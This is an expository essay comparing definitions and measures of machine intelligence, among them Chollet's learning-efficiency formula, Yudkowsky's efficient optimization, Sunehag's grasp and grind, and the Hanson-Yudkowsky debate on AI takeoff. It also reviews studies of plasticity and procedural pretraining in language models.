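$IS_t$ is the system at step $t$, and $data_t$ is the situation, response and feedback at that step. The term in brackets is the number of bits by which the new data could reduce the part of the solution that the system lacks. Noise adds nothing to the total because it doesn't help the system reach the solution.

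The total measures what an ideal learner could have extracted from each step, regardless of how much the actual system absorbed. Suppose a lesson contains 100 relevant bits. If a system learns all of them the first time, repeating the lesson offers nothing new and adds no experience. If it learns none of them, all 100 bits are still new and count again. A slow learner's experience can therefore exceed 1, which is the maximum for priors.

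### The full formula

Chollet combines these quantities as follows:

$$I_{IS} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T} p_C\, \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

$I_{IS}$ is the intelligence of the system $IS$. $T$ is a task in the scope, which is the set of tasks under consideration. $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as sufficient on $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. $C$ is a curriculum, $p_C$ is its probability, and $Cur_T$ is the set of curricula after which the system reaches sufficient skill. The fraction divides generalization difficulty by priors plus experience. A second version of the formula replaces the sufficient skill level with the highest level the system can reach.

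Curricula that end in failure add nothing to the sum. If a system succeeds in 70 percent of cases, with a ratio of 1.2 in each, its expected ratio for that task is 0.84.

Fast learning alone isn't enough for a positive score. A system must learn something that also works in situations unlike the ones it trained on. In the coin game described earlier, "always guess two" is the best policy in both training and evaluation. The generalization difficulty is therefore zero, and the game adds nothing to the table learner's score, however quickly the learner finds that policy. Deep Blue also gets zero on this game, because it never learns to play.

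### A worked example

Suppose three systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is only one task, each system always succeeds, and the weights are 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Ratio | Ratio without priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| System with a head start | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

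The quick learner's priors and experience add up to 0.5, so its ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The slow learner's add up to 1.5, so its ratio is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. On Chollet's measure the quick learner is three times as intelligent, although an evaluator who saw only the final scores would rate the two equally.

A total of 0.5 means the quick learner succeeded with information covering only half of the shortest solution. This is possible because the learner can succeed with any program that has enough skill, not just the shortest one.

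Leaving out priors hardly changes the comparison between the quick learner and the slow one, but it greatly overstates the intelligence of the system with a head start. That system needed very little practice because its developers had already supplied much of the solution. It ties with the quick learner when priors are included, but looks four times as intelligent when they are left out.

The full formula also stops developers from raising the score by building in more knowledge of the task. If they raise the system's priors from 0.4 to 0.9, only a tenth of the solution is left to learn, so its generalization difficulty can't exceed 0.1. With 0.1 of experience, its ratio drops from 1.2 to at most 0.1. Built-in knowledge of a task lowers the ratio by both increasing the denominator and reducing the numerator.

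### Nobody can compute the score

Every quantity in the formula except the weights, the skill level and the probabilities depends on algorithmic complexity, which no program can compute. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no program can even estimate it to within a fixed error.

To see why, suppose that a program 10,000 bits long could estimate the complexity of any string to within 100 bits. A slightly longer program could use it to search for a string with an estimate above 1,000,100 bits, and print the first one it found. The true complexity of that string would be more than a million bits. But a program of little more than 10,000 bits would have printed it, which is a contradiction.

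The upper limits on complexity that compression programs provide are less useful for measuring generalization difficulty than for measuring the information in a text. Generalization difficulty is one complexity divided by another, and upper limits on both aren't enough to determine whether the ratio is high or low.

Gurevich also shows that the result can depend on the programming language. Changing the language can add a fixed amount to a complexity, which matters little for very long strings but can seriously affect a ratio. Suppose a task's generalization difficulty is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 1/100. In a language where every complexity is a million bits higher, the same task's difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, the top of the scale.

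Comparisons between systems are affected less. In the worked example, adding a million bits to every complexity leaves the quick learner's priors and experience at 500 bits in total and the slow learner's at 1,500, because priors and experience are each calculated as a difference between complexities, so the extra million cancels out. Their ratios rise to about 2,000 and 667, but the quick learner still scores three times as high. Averages over several tasks are less reliable, since the change can inflate scores on some tasks much more than on others. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing one language in advance that contains little built-in information, as Gurevich allows.

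Gurevich doesn't think Chollet's approach depends on the formalism, which Chollet uses to express ideas and not to prove theorems. Chollet likewise presents the definition as a useful tool for guiding research and designing tests, without claiming it is the one true definition of intelligence. This is a reasonable defense, but it also limits what the formula can do, so nobody can plot Chollet's score for successive AI systems and extrapolate the curve.

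In practice, test designers try to equalize participants' priors and experience instead of calculating them. They give every participant the same few examples of an unfamiliar task and choose tasks that require only knowledge everyone can be expected to have. If they succeed, differences in performance reflect differences in learning efficiency.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares five families of AGI definition, rates Chollet's highly for how readily evaluators can turn it into a test. The rating is due to the puzzle tests, which anyone can run, rather than the formula. The paper's sharpest criticism is that the puzzles may measure an aptitude for one kind of abstract problem rather than general intelligence. Defenders answer that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so a system that fails them must be missing something. The paper calls that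 answer reasonable but treats the strictness of the test as a choice that affects the verdict.

### The choice of tasks, values and teaching

Chollet's formula leaves the scope of tasks and their values to the evaluator, so two evaluators can rank the same systems differently without either making a mistake. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* compares the problem to defining physical fitness. LeBron James is obviously fit and would learn to juggle faster than most people, but if fitness meant performance at an average place in the solar system, every human would score zero. Human intelligence is similarly specialized. People easily spot a short path but are very bad at finding the longest one, and they fail at simple puzzles in four dimensions.

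Chollet accepts this and openly chooses a human frame of reference. He argues that measuring intelligence makes no sense without specifying a scope, and that the scope that matters most to us is the range of tasks people can handle. His chosen priors are also human and come from what psychologists call core knowledge, which people are born with or acquire soon after birth. It includes the ideas that the world contains separate objects and that some of them pursue goals, along with basic geometry and a sense of number.

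Chen objects that this makes the definition anthropocentric. That is a drawback if the definition is meant to cover every kind of mind. It is less of a problem for comparing machines with people, because an evaluator has to choose some set of tasks anyway, much as Legg and Hutter had to choose weights.

The required level of skill also affects the ranking. Chen imagines one student who learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90 percent of a subject, and another who starts slowly but later overtakes the first. Suppose the fast starter needs 10 lessons to reach 90 percent and 100 to reach 99 percent, while the slow starter needs 30 and 60. The fast starter is then the more efficient learner at a threshold of 90 percent, but the slow starter is more efficient at 99 percent. The evaluator has to choose a threshold to apply the formula, and that choice can reverse the ranking. Chen concludes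 that the definition wrongly assumes a constant rate of learning, but the formula makes no such assumption.

The score also depends on how a system is taught. A system given well-ordered lessons may reach the threshold with less repetition than if it were given the same lessons in random order. It would then score higher without any change to its design. Chollet acknowledges that better curricula raise the intelligence a system displays. This complicates comparisons between systems that different companies have trained in different ways.

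Chen also raises the problem Woodrow's definition had, that children learn better than adults in many studies. A defender of the learning-efficiency definition could accept that intelligence declines with age, as fluid intelligence does. That is harder to accept if "intelligence" means only learning efficiency, because a surgeon would then become less intelligent over a career while getting better at surgery.

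Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant told Gurevich that Chollet has a model, but asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. The best answer is probably the ability to handle tasks that neither the system nor its developers anticipated. People recognize and value that ability, whether or not they would call it intelligence.

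### Is pretraining a prior or experience?

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, and people then give it new tasks. In Chollet's formula, a system's priors are whatever it contains when the training phase begins, but the evaluator decides when that phase begins.

Suppose the system with a head start in the worked example is a language model whose priors of 0.4 all came from pretraining. It then needed only 0.1 of experience with the new task. If pretraining counts as a prior, the model's ratio is 1.2.

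Experience can also be counted from the start of pretraining, when the network was blank. Language models often need to see a fact many times before they store it, as the biography experiments showed. Suppose this model was trained on the relevant information 50 times before absorbing any of it. Its experience is then 50 times 0.4, plus the final 0.1, or 20.1 in total. With the generalization difficulty still at 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.03. An evaluator who ignores pretraining and counts only the examples in the new task gets a ratio of 6.

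The three scores differ by a factor of up to 200, although the model and its performance are the same. Two of them include pretraining. The score of 1.2 measures how efficiently the finished model learns, which matters to a customer with an unfamiliar task. The 0.03 is for the training method that produced the model, and it matters more to someone asking whether AI researchers have found a good way for machines to learn. The score of 6 omits the priors, which is the mistake that Chollet's definition was meant to prevent.

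People who treat pretraining as a prior often compare it to evolution, arguing that humans don't start from nothing either because natural selection shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. *The data black hole at the center of AI* rejects the comparison. It puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 percent codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. (Zheng and Meister's upper limit is smaller, at less than one gigabyte.) The genome therefore has no room for anything like a pretrained network. The essay suggests that evolution found good learning rules and goals, and that people acquire the equivalent of trained weights during their own lives.

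On that view, pretraining is experience, and models receive far more of it than people do. The essay estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) before adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. These figures count raw text, but Chollet's measure counts only relevant new information, so the gap in experience as he defines it could be much smaller or larger.

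The essay's other argument holds even if pretraining is treated as a prior. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each skill they want a pretrained model to acquire. If that is typical, models are inefficient learners whether or not we count pretraining as part of their learning.

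It is hard to tell from a finished model whether it learns efficiently or had already acquired the relevant knowledge. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) distinguishes pretraining, which gives a network information about the task, from what it calls prior-training, which teaches a network how to learn by giving it a tendency to favor certain kinds of solution. If ChatGPT did well as a model of how children learn language, researchers couldn't tell whether it had a good learning bias or had already been trained on the language. Prior-training avoids this problem because the researchers choose the bias.

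Low learning efficiency also matters less to AI developers than it would to a student. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the example of a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before becoming a competent developer. Training that person would make no sense, because the reading would last into old age and the person could then work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of uses. A forecaster who looked only at learning efficiency could therefore seriously underestimate how much useful skill machines will gain.

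### Computing cost

Chollet's main formula counts only information, so a system that learns from three examples gets the same score whether it computes for a second or uses a data center for a year.

Chollet's formula favors brute-force search because it counts a program's built-in knowledge against it but not the amount of searching it does. According to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, the best entry in an early contest based on Chollet's puzzles tried combinations of about 100 functions that its author had written in advance. There are 100 million ways to chain four such functions. In the extreme case, an ideal learner that weighed every possible program against the evidence would probably score extremely well because it would need very little data, but it would need unlimited computing power.

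Chen takes Chollet to be assuming unlimited data and computing power. Chen is wrong about data, since the formula is designed to penalize systems that need a lot of it, but closer to right about computing power, which the formula doesn't count. Chollet left it out deliberately because he judged efficiency with information to be the most useful target for AI research at the time. He suggests that others could add terms for computation, time, energy or the risk a learner faces while gathering experience.

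### Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimization

An older definition already took the use of resources into account. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering the future toward outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky measures it by the fraction of all possible outcomes that would have been at least as good, by the agent's own standards, as the one it achieved. If that fraction is one in 1,024, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. Dividing this power by the resources used gives the agent's efficiency.

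The term "cross-domain" in Yudkowsky's definition excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can build what the other does. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky also counts Deep Blue as a specialist. He expects an intelligent system to cope with changed rules or things it has never seen, which brings his definition close to Chollet's.

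If intelligence is defined as efficiency, evolution has little or none. Natural selection has solved problems in an enormous range of domains, but only by running millions of real experiments. Yudkowsky rates evolution's intelligence at about zero and quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years.

Yudkowsky was responding partly to a suggestion that researchers could measure an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He borrowed from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said programmers should regard lines of code as "lines spent", not lines produced. Hardware is likewise an input, so a system that needs more of it for the same result is less intelligent.

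*Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, lists similar ideas from other AI researchers. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, starts with Legg and Hutter's definition, calls what it measures "optimization power", and then accounts for the resources used.

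The same machine can score differently under Yudkowsky's definition and Chollet's. If engineers move a system onto chips that do the same work with half the energy, its efficiency rises under Yudkowsky's definition but stays the same under Chollet's. Broad knowledge that helps a system find good solutions quickly will usually raise its score under Yudkowsky's definition, because only the resources needed to store and use that knowledge count against the system. Chollet's formula treats the relevant part of that knowledge as a prior, which lowers the score.

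The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by "resources" makes little sense because time, memory and steel have no common unit. He would instead describe how output on each task changes as each input changes, the way economists describe a factory, although it would still be hard to say which input counts as intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents often reach their goals by new routes that eliminate the intermediate steps such a description depends on. He may be right, but his reply doesn't provide a common unit. Chollet avoids this difficulty by counting only information, for which the bit is a natural unit even if nobody can compute the totals.

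A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised a different problem. Suppose a supercomputer thinks at the level of a third-grader, while a phone with a thousandth of the resources thinks at the level of a second-grader. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but the phone is far more efficient. Yudkowsky's essay already allows for such cases by keeping optimization power as a separate quantity for judging how much effect a system can have on the world.

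## How knowledge and efficiency depend on each other

The supercomputer and the phone are easier to compare at several limits on computing steps than by a single ratio. An examiner could allow each machine the same number of steps, record how well it does, and then repeat the test with more steps. The phone might do better with a million steps and the supercomputer with a trillion. In *From Grind to Grasp*, the Google DeepMind researcher Sunehag (2026) builds a theory of knowledge and intelligence on comparisons like this. In that theory, how efficiently a system performs a task depends heavily on what it has stored from earlier work.

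### Grasp and grind

Sunehag uses "grasp" to mean the performance a system reaches at each work budget when the outside information it receives is fixed. A system with low grasp can still succeed through "grind", which means doing a lot of work. A novice chess player may need a long calculation to understand a position that an expert understands almost immediately. If both choose the same move, a test that checks only the move will rate them equally.

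Outside information has to stay fixed when comparing efficiency, because a hint can reduce the work a program does without making it any better at searching. Suppose a program looks for a secret string of 20 binary digits by testing every possibility in order, and the right one comes last. The program makes 1,048,576 tests. If someone gives it the first 10 digits, it needs only 1,024, and with all 20 digits it needs one.

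Sunehag starts with the least work a system needs to reach a given level of performance:

$$w_r^{\tau,q}(\lambda) = \min\{\mathrm{Work}_r(p) : |p| \le \lambda \text{ and the output reaches level } q\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the task, $q$ is the level of performance, and $r$ is the state of the system, including everything it has stored. The hint or instruction is $p$, and it can be at most $\lambda$ symbols long. The system's grasp at a work budget $w$ is then the set of levels it can afford:

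$$G_r^{\tau}(\lambda, w) = \{q : w_r^{\tau,q}(\lambda) \le w\}$$

One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can reach every level the other can, with no more work. Often neither dominates. Suppose one chess engine plays at club level with 1,000 steps per move and at master level with a million, while another needs 10,000 steps for club level but only 100,000 for master level. The first engine is better if each move is limited to 1,000 steps, but the second is better if the limit is 100,000.

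Grasp is easier to measure than Chollet's score, but a successful run gives only an upper limit on the least work the system needs. To prove that the system couldn't have succeeded with less, someone would have to rule out every run that uses less work. In practice, AI developers plot a model's test scores against the tokens it used or the money spent running it, and both are rough substitutes for computing steps.

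### How stored results save work

Sunehag uses "work-reducing information" to mean stored information that lowers the minimum work a system needs for a task, all else being equal. An engineer can measure it by removing one component and repeating the test.

A chess endgame table, for example, lists whether each position with only a few pieces left is won, lost or drawn. Like the table of best moves described earlier, it adds almost no information to the rules of chess, but it saves an engine an enormous amount of computation. A comparison of grasp reflects this saving.

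Suppose an engine needs 10 million steps to play a certain kind of endgame perfectly without a table and 1,000 steps with one. The table saves 9,999,000 steps each time. If the table took a trillion steps to build, it saves that many after about 100,000 such endgames.

Neural networks can store the results of earlier work less literally. A chess engine normally searches through continuations before it chooses a move. Researchers have trained a network on the values that an engine's search gave to different moves, and Sunehag notes that such a network can play strongly without searching. Chess games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded, so the network must be using what it learned from the engine's searches to judge new positions quickly, not just looking up old results.

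Stored information can also save a lot of work while taking up very little space. For example, suppose each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from the cell on its right and 0 if the two match. A program that simulates each step needs 524,800 updates to find one cell's value after 1,024 steps. But the cell ends up as 1 exactly when its starting value differs from that of the cell 1,024 places to its right, so a program that contains this rule only has to move along the row and compare two cells. The rule fits in a sentence, while an endgame table can fill a disk, so the number of bits a system stores is a poor guide to how much work they save.

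Training can have a similar effect on a language model. Suppose an earlier version of a model solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts, a later version solves it in 40 percent, and a program can recognize a correct answer. To have at least a 90 percent chance of success, the earlier version needs 22 attempts and the later one needs 5. The earlier version could already produce the answer, but training reduced the number of attempts needed to get it.

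The products of one system's grind can improve another's grasp. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents had used about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Sunehag argues that such a proof improves human grasp only if it gives people ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. A paper posted the day after OpenAI's report offers some early evidence of reuse. It describes using a language model to inspect the computer-checkable version of the proof, and building on it to prove a further result.

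Sunehag uses "acquisition depth" to measure the separate work of building a table or training a network. It is the least work needed to bring a system from some starting point to a given capability. Sunehag relates Chollet's definition of intelligence to acquisition depth rather than to grasp, although Chollet counts information and Sunehag counts computing steps. A program that looks up moves in a finished endgame table uses its knowledge with almost no computation, yet it may be unable to learn anything. Efficient use and efficient learning therefore need separate measurements, even though everyday talk about efficiency often treats them as the same thing.

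Grasp also has the weakness that Chollet wanted to avoid, because a system that has memorized a test's answers will have an excellent grasp of that test. Sunehag treats dominance as a view of intelligence only when it holds across a broad family of tasks, so the evaluator must again decide which tasks to include.

### Where the system ends

Whether stored information counts in a system's favor depends on where the evaluator draws the system's boundary. A chess engine, for example, might keep its endgame table on a separate disk. If the evaluator includes the disk in the system, the table is part of the system's knowledge and the system gets credit for what it contains. If the evaluator includes only the engine, the table is an outside resource and the system gets no credit for its contents, even though reading the table takes work in both cases.

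The same problem is common with language models. Developers often run a model inside a controller, a program that writes prompts, collects the model's drafts, tests them and decides whether to try again. Suppose the controller collects 20 drafts and returns the only one that passes its test. An evaluator who counts the whole workflow as the system has to include the work of producing and checking all 20 drafts, while one who counts only the model leaves out the controller's work and treats the prompts it writes as outside information.

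When people say that a model knows something, they sometimes mean the weights alone and sometimes the whole workflow. Either boundary can be reasonable, and Sunehag asks only that it stay fixed within a comparison. It is easy to move the boundary by mistake when measuring progress. For example, if a developer tests last year's model alone and this year's model with a search engine and a library of saved solutions, the improvement in the score reflects both better weights and access to more stored work.

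### Content against architecture

Stored knowledge clearly makes a system more efficient at using what it has, but whether it also makes the system a better learner is less clear. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was their word for a very rapid increase in an AI system's abilities.

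They described the choice as one between content and architecture. According to Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on the debate, Hanson defined content as a system's small modular features and architecture as its most important and least modular ones. Facts, routines and strategies are content, while the overall design that governs how a system learns is architecture. Content is therefore close to a system's stock of knowledge, and architecture is one of the main causes of its learning efficiency.

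Hanson took his view partly from Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s wrote Eurisko, a program that tried to improve itself. In Hanson's summary, Lenat concluded from Eurisko that "AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little". Someone who knows chemistry learns much more from a chemistry paper than someone who doesn't, and the same might be true of machines. Lenat's plan was for people to write down common-sense knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to ask questions, read, and learn on its own.

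Hanson compared a mind to New York City. The city's roads, subways and pipes are far from ideal, and an architect could design a better layout for an empty patch of desert. Hardly anyone would move there, because New York's value comes from the vast number of people and specific activities already in it. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 summary of his position, Hanson added evidence from the history of technology that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that even the large ones usually need many small ones to support them.

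If this is right, a single discovery is unlikely to make one machine vastly more capable than all others. A project working alone would have to out-learn the rest of the world, which would be sharing improvements. Hanson thought economic growth might become much faster once machines did more of the thinking, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence was "about being able to learn lots of things", not about knowing them. A machine with the right design could read the content it needed on the internet, so people wouldn't have to enter it. He guessed that about ten more major insights, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect, would be enough to build such a machine. He also expected a well-designed mind to need less data and fewer computing operations than a person. One project might find the last insight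 before anyone else, and its machine could then improve its own design and pull far ahead. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if this took two years instead of a week.

Yudkowsky's best evidence that better designs exist was that human reasoning has many known flaws, which a machine could correct. Hanson replied that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell anyone how to build a car. His analogy is a good answer to the claim that large improvements will be easy to find, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

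The two positions are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky's "architecture" included a kind of knowledge, such as knowing to look for causes in the environment, which Chollet would call a prior. Hanson accepted that some designs learn faster than others. A better design can learn more from the same text, and a system that knows more can learn faster with the same design. Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly disagreed about how much design and knowledge each contribute.

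### Chimpanzees and people

Both men used human evolution as evidence. Yudkowsky pointed out that people and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA and have nearly all the same brain areas, some of which are larger in people. Their ancestors separated only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much complex new machinery in the brain. Yet only people do science. Chimpanzees know things that most people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but this knowledge doesn't put them ahead of people in any branch of science. Yudkowsky concluded that a small improvement in design can have enormous effects.

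Hanson attributed the gap to culture, meaning the knowledge people pass on to one another. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands gave people more uses for it. *Debating Yudkowsky* argues that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, after which knowledge can accumulate. Crossing that threshold could produce a sudden change without a large change in the brain. Hanson also suggested that if some people with improved brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would outcompete them because of everything it had already built up.

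The fairest way to decide between the two explanations would be to raise apes in human culture. Yudkowsky cited Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around researchers and learned some human skills as an infant by watching them try to teach his mother. Kanzi became famous for his abilities but never did anything like science. Hanson answered that most animals can't take part in human society because they are unwilling to follow orders, and that chimpanzees fail even at simple jobs they seem clever enough to do. This is a fair objection to judging apes by the work they do in human society, but it doesn't explain why Kanzi, who was willing to learn from people, learned so much less than a child does.

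The cases fit into a small table.

| | Little accumulated culture | Modern human culture |
|---|---|---|
| **Ape brain** | Wild chimpanzees | Kanzi |
| **Human brain** | People 50,000 years ago | People today |

Culture made a huge difference to people, whose brains have changed little in 50,000 years, and a much smaller difference to the bonobo Kanzi, so its value seems to depend on the brain that receives it. The brain's value seems to depend on culture too. Hanson notes that whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, but did not immediately make it larger. The evidence is thin, since Kanzi is one animal and people 50,000 years ago already had language and tools. But if the effects of brains and culture multiply, the human lead can't be divided into a share due to each.

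In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed what this means for machines. Ngo had once found it fairly convincing to argue that AI would rise suddenly because humans had. He changed his mind after concluding that a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human rise, and that nothing similar would happen when people train AI. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn from, and Ngo thinks they would have developed more gradually if they had. AI systems can learn from humans, who can also do what the systems can't yet do.

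Yudkowsky replied that AI has its own advantages, because developers can run more and more of an AI system, while nobody can join two brains together or make one ten times larger. He also thought it a mistake to treat culture as a one-time accident. If human history contained a threshold, the history of AI will probably contain some too, even if nobody can predict what they are. Ngo's argument is strong against the claim that AI must repeat the human pattern, because language models learn from human culture from the beginning, but it is weaker against other kinds of thresholds.

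They also disagreed about what GPT-3's wide knowledge was worth. Yudkowsky called the model "more well-read at its lower level of intelligence" than a person at the 10th percentile of ability. Ngo proposed comparing their skill by giving such a person an economics textbook for a month and then checking the person's answers against GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that the two would have learned from different material. He said a fair test would equalize their experience by having the person read about 1,000 online arguments about inflation.

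Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-3's way of recombining sentences was anything like science. He may have been right about GPT-3, but his doubt doesn't hold for its successors, since language-model agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof within five years.

### How the predictions turned out

Lenat's project, Cyc, tested the most literal form of the idea that machines needed more knowledge. It was a huge collection of statements about the everyday world that people wrote by hand in a logical language. In 2008 Hanson admired its size and scope, and said that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import it.

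Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless and proposed testing AI programs by replacing every English name in them with a random string of letters and seeing what they could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc would turn out to know almost nothing, because the meaning of its statements was in the minds of the people reading them. Hanson replied that replacing every word a person hears with a random one would also leave that person unable to hold a conversation.

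Language models support part of each argument. They receive words as arbitrary numbers, and they would learn just as well if a developer consistently swapped the numbers before training. So a system can acquire a great deal of knowledge from the relations between symbols alone, which Yudkowsky's test makes look doubtful. But language models find those relations in an enormous amount of ordinary text instead of storing a list that people wrote for them.

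By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc "still doesn't learn fast", and suggested that it might have too little content or the wrong kind. Developers of today's leading models train them on text and don't need to import Cyc. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but its failure is much weaker evidence against the idea that knowledge helps learning, because its statements may have been in a form that a learning program couldn't use.

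The size of modern AI programs is also evidence, but it is easy to misread. Suppose the code that defines and trains an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 100 kilobytes. The finished model, at 16 gigabytes, is 160,000 times as large. A programmer can increase the number of layers from 10 to 100 by typing one more zero, which gives the layers about ten times as many weights in total. If we count only the code, AI is a matter of a few short ideas, as Yudkowsky expected, but if we count the weights, it is a matter of vast content, as Hanson expected.

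Issawiki suggests separating the learning program from what it learns. The program can be simple even if what it learns is complicated and detailed. People don't have to write that detail themselves, so the amount of it doesn't show that AI needs decades of programming. But a short program can't supply facts about the world by itself. Nearly everything specific in a language model's weights comes from its training data, which other people wrote. Something similar may be true of people, whose genomes are small compared with what they learn.

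People who have since assessed the debate still disagree about several other points, including how much algorithms matter compared with computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than larger computers, and guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a human-level mind. Hanson expected the abilities of future machines to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". The growth of AI since 2012 looks much more like Hanson's description. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that much of the computing power behind that growth would have been useless without newer designs such as the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, and that researchers who had known about the transformer in 2008 could have made a lot of progress with the hardware of the time.

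The importance of human knowledge is also disputed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a well-designed system can do without centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve this quickly. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play any number of games against itself. Large language models, which handle the widest range of tasks of any AI systems, began by learning from a large share of everything people have written.

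Hanson also expected AI projects to adopt common standards and share improvements, while Yudkowsky compared them to species that can't exchange genes. Most language models now use variants of one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can spread quickly. Designs have been easier to share than Yudkowsky expected, but what the models have learned is harder to share. Averaging the weights of two models can combine their abilities if both started from the same trained network, but it usually fails if they were trained separately from scratch. Developers can instead train one model on another's answers, or start again with more text.

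### Does pretraining make a system a better learner?

Pretrained models are much better evidence than Cyc that knowledge speeds up learning. In 2020, GPT-3 could perform many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A network with the same design but random weights could not have used those examples, so the difference came from what GPT-3 had already learned.

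It is less clear how much such a model learns from the examples. If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations, the model only has to recognize that the task is translation, because it learned French during pretraining. Researchers can test learning more directly by training a model on something unfamiliar and measuring how quickly it improves. A network's ability to keep learning is called its "plasticity". A network can lose plasticity without forgetting what it learned earlier, so that it still performs old tasks but learns new ones slowly.

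In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its predictions improved. They discarded the copy afterward, so Vietnamese stayed new to the original model.

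More pretraining helped larger models at first and then began to hurt. A model with 83 million parameters started to get worse at learning Vietnamese only after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens, while models with 5 million and 12 million got worse after the first. The largest model, with 314 million, improved by a little more than 1.5 percent before it began to decline. These changes are small, and they exclude the effect of the first cycle. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. They expect even large models to lose the ability to adapt efficiently after long enough training. That is a considerable extrapolation, since today's leading models are far larger than any they tested.

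Other experiments also suggest that a model's current performance is a poor guide to how well it will learn. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extra pretraining on general web text can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), researchers pretrained nine versions of a model with about a billion parameters, varying the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero during training. They then fine-tuned each version on six sets of reasoning problems. The version that was best after pretraining was not always best after fine-tuning. At each learning rate, stronger weight decay during pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning.

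The way a model acquires its experience can also affect how quickly it learns later. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) took pairs of identical copies of a small language model and gave both copies in each pair the same sequence of rewards. One copy's answers determined the rewards, while the other received them regardless of its answers. When both then had to learn a new task, the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in every pair. An ordinary evaluation before the new task might not have revealed any difference between them.

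In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that learning efficiency can rise without more facts. Before ordinary pretraining, they briefly trained models on sequences that simple programs had generated, such as sorted lists and sets with the duplicates removed. These sequences contain no facts about the world. Yet models that had seen them needed only 55 percent as much ordinary English text to reach the same loss as models that hadn't. The figure was 67 percent for computer code and 86 percent for a collection of mathematics problems. The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters, so the savings may not be as large for much bigger ones.

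In a smaller test, Jiang and colleagues had models find one item in a list of 30 pairs. Training them first on sequences of balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, raised accuracy from 10 to 98 percent. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the best training sequences for each task, which kept the symbols but destroyed their order. The models had evidently learned from the structure of the sequences, probably picking up ways to keep track of items and copy them.

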